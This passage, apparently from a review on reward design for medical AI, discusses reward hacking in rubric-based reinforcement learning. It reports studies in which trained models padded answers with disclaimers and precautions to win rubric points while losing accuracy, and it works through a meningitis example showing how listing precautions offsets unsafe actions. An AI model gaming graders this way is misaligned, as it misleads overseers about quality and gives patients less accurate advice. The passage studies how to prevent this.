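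*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Three leading models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained with medical rubrics. They picked the answer from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the answer from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

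About 90% of the weight in those rubrics went to criteria that rewarded including something. A model could meet some of the safety criteria with a standard disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a weak judge made the gaming worse. With a weak judge, the three leading models rejected 39% of the trained model's newly earned points near the start of training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

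Language models did the judging in both studies, so doctors might not see quite the same decline. Both studies also used RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, for training. Rubrics written by doctors may be harder to game, but about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics is also for including something in the answer. NOHARM's precision term gives some protection because harmful or doubtful extras lower the score, but harmless precautions on the list would still raise it.

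### Disagreement and luck

Doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) used 29,511 such judgements from HealthBench to measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Doctors scored 0.67 against one another, and a language model scored 0.70 against the doctors. Agreement on harm was much lower in the audit. Language models don't solve this problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which different models' absolute scores hardly agreed.

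NOHARM partly avoids the problem by having specialists rate the harm of each action in advance. For the actions they considered clearly right or wrong, all three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. The automatic grader then only has to check whether a reply contains each action. It agreed with doctors on this about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

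A trainer could try to avoid these disagreements by rewarding the patient's recovery, but individual outcomes depend heavily on luck. Suppose 8% of patients die with one treatment and 10% with another, and a trainer compares one patient from each treatment group. In 84% of pairs, both patients live or both die. In the remaining pairs, the worse treatment looks better 44% of the time.

Hospital records also show only what happened after the treatment that doctors chose. If doctors reserve a strong drug for the sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often than those who don't, even when it helps. A simulator can test every treatment on the same patient, but the reward then depends on the simulator's estimate of what would have happened.

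### Why the diagnosis should stay in the reward

Diagnosis is still useful as part of a larger reward. It is easy to check, and the clinicians in the audit agreed on it far more than on harm. It is also harder to fake than a rubric score. If the model has to name a single disease, a longer answer doesn't help. Hua and colleagues found that without that rule, models can add rare diseases to a list.

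Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a small model with a combined reward in which the checkable answer dominates:

reward = 10 × (correct answer) + (form of the reasoning, up to 1.5) + 0.5 × (consistency, up to 1)

A wrong answer can earn at most 2, and a right one earns at least 10. On one set of exam questions held out from training, the model scored 58%, compared with 49% for a version trained with an ordinary GRPO reward. The extra terms reward the layout of the reasoning, not treatment. The experiment therefore shows that a trainer can add other goals without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show that patient management would improve.

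The smaller reward terms matter most when the diagnosis is easy. If every attempt in a GRPO group names the right disease, the 10 points for a correct diagnosis cancel out, and the other terms alone determine which attempts training reinforces. If management scores replaced those terms, they would have the most influence on cases the model already diagnoses reliably. In the audit, patients in such cases still often received unsafe decisions. But the incentive to pad answers would also be strongest in those groups.

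*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, argues that tests of medical agents should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs. The article is about testing, but a trainer could reward the same things. The trainer would then have to decide whether good results on one of them should make up for an unsafe action.

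### One patient under a combined reward

The 64-year-old woman with suspected meningitis and a weak right arm needs antibiotics within an hour, and a brain scan before the lumbar puncture. Suppose that in this simulator early antibiotics would make her cultures sterile, and that the judge accepts only the exact bacterium as a diagnosis.

Let D be 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and let M be the share of management points earned on a rubric, from 0 to 1. One possible weighted sum is

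R = 0.6D + 0.4M − (penalty × number of unsafe actions)

With a hard limit, any trajectory with an unsafe action earns 0, and the others earn 0.6D + 0.4M. The values below are invented.

| Plan | D | M | Unsafe actions | Weighted sum, penalty 0.3 | Weighted sum, penalty 0.5 | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puncture at once, then antibiotics | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| The same, with a long list of precautions | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0 |
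| Antibiotics, then scan, then puncture | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With a penalty of 0.3, the plan with the dangerous puncture gets a higher weighted sum than the safe plan. A penalty of 0.5 puts the safe plan just ahead of the first plan, but a model can regain the lost points by listing precautions. The safe plan scores best only if the penalty is above 0.6, which is more than the whole diagnosis is worth. Under the hard limit, listing precautions cannot compensate for the puncture.

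A more sensible rule for grading the diagnosis would also help. If the judge accepted "bacterial meningitis", the safe plan would earn 0.96 and score highest under all three rewards. The trainer could also subtract a small penalty for each test to discourage waste. This penalty would decide between equally safe plans.

Some tests already use strict rules of this kind. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents, counts a case as passed only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The constrained training in *GPAgentBench-2K* is less strict because it limits the average penalty for errors, so it can allow an occasional error.

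A hard limit has drawbacks in training. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe decisions, about 23% of safe trajectories with five decisions will receive no reward. If every attempt in a group breaks the limit, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that patient. If only harmful actions count toward the limit, a model can stay within it by doing nothing, which would have been a severe error in 37% of the NOHARM cases.

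A hard limit therefore works best for a short list of errors that doctors agree on and a program can check, such as a tenfold overdose, an order without a required laboratory test, or a failure to give antibiotics when meningitis is likely. More debatable choices, such as which of two reasonable scans to order first, fit better in the weighted part of the reward, where a judge's mistake removes a few points instead of the whole score.
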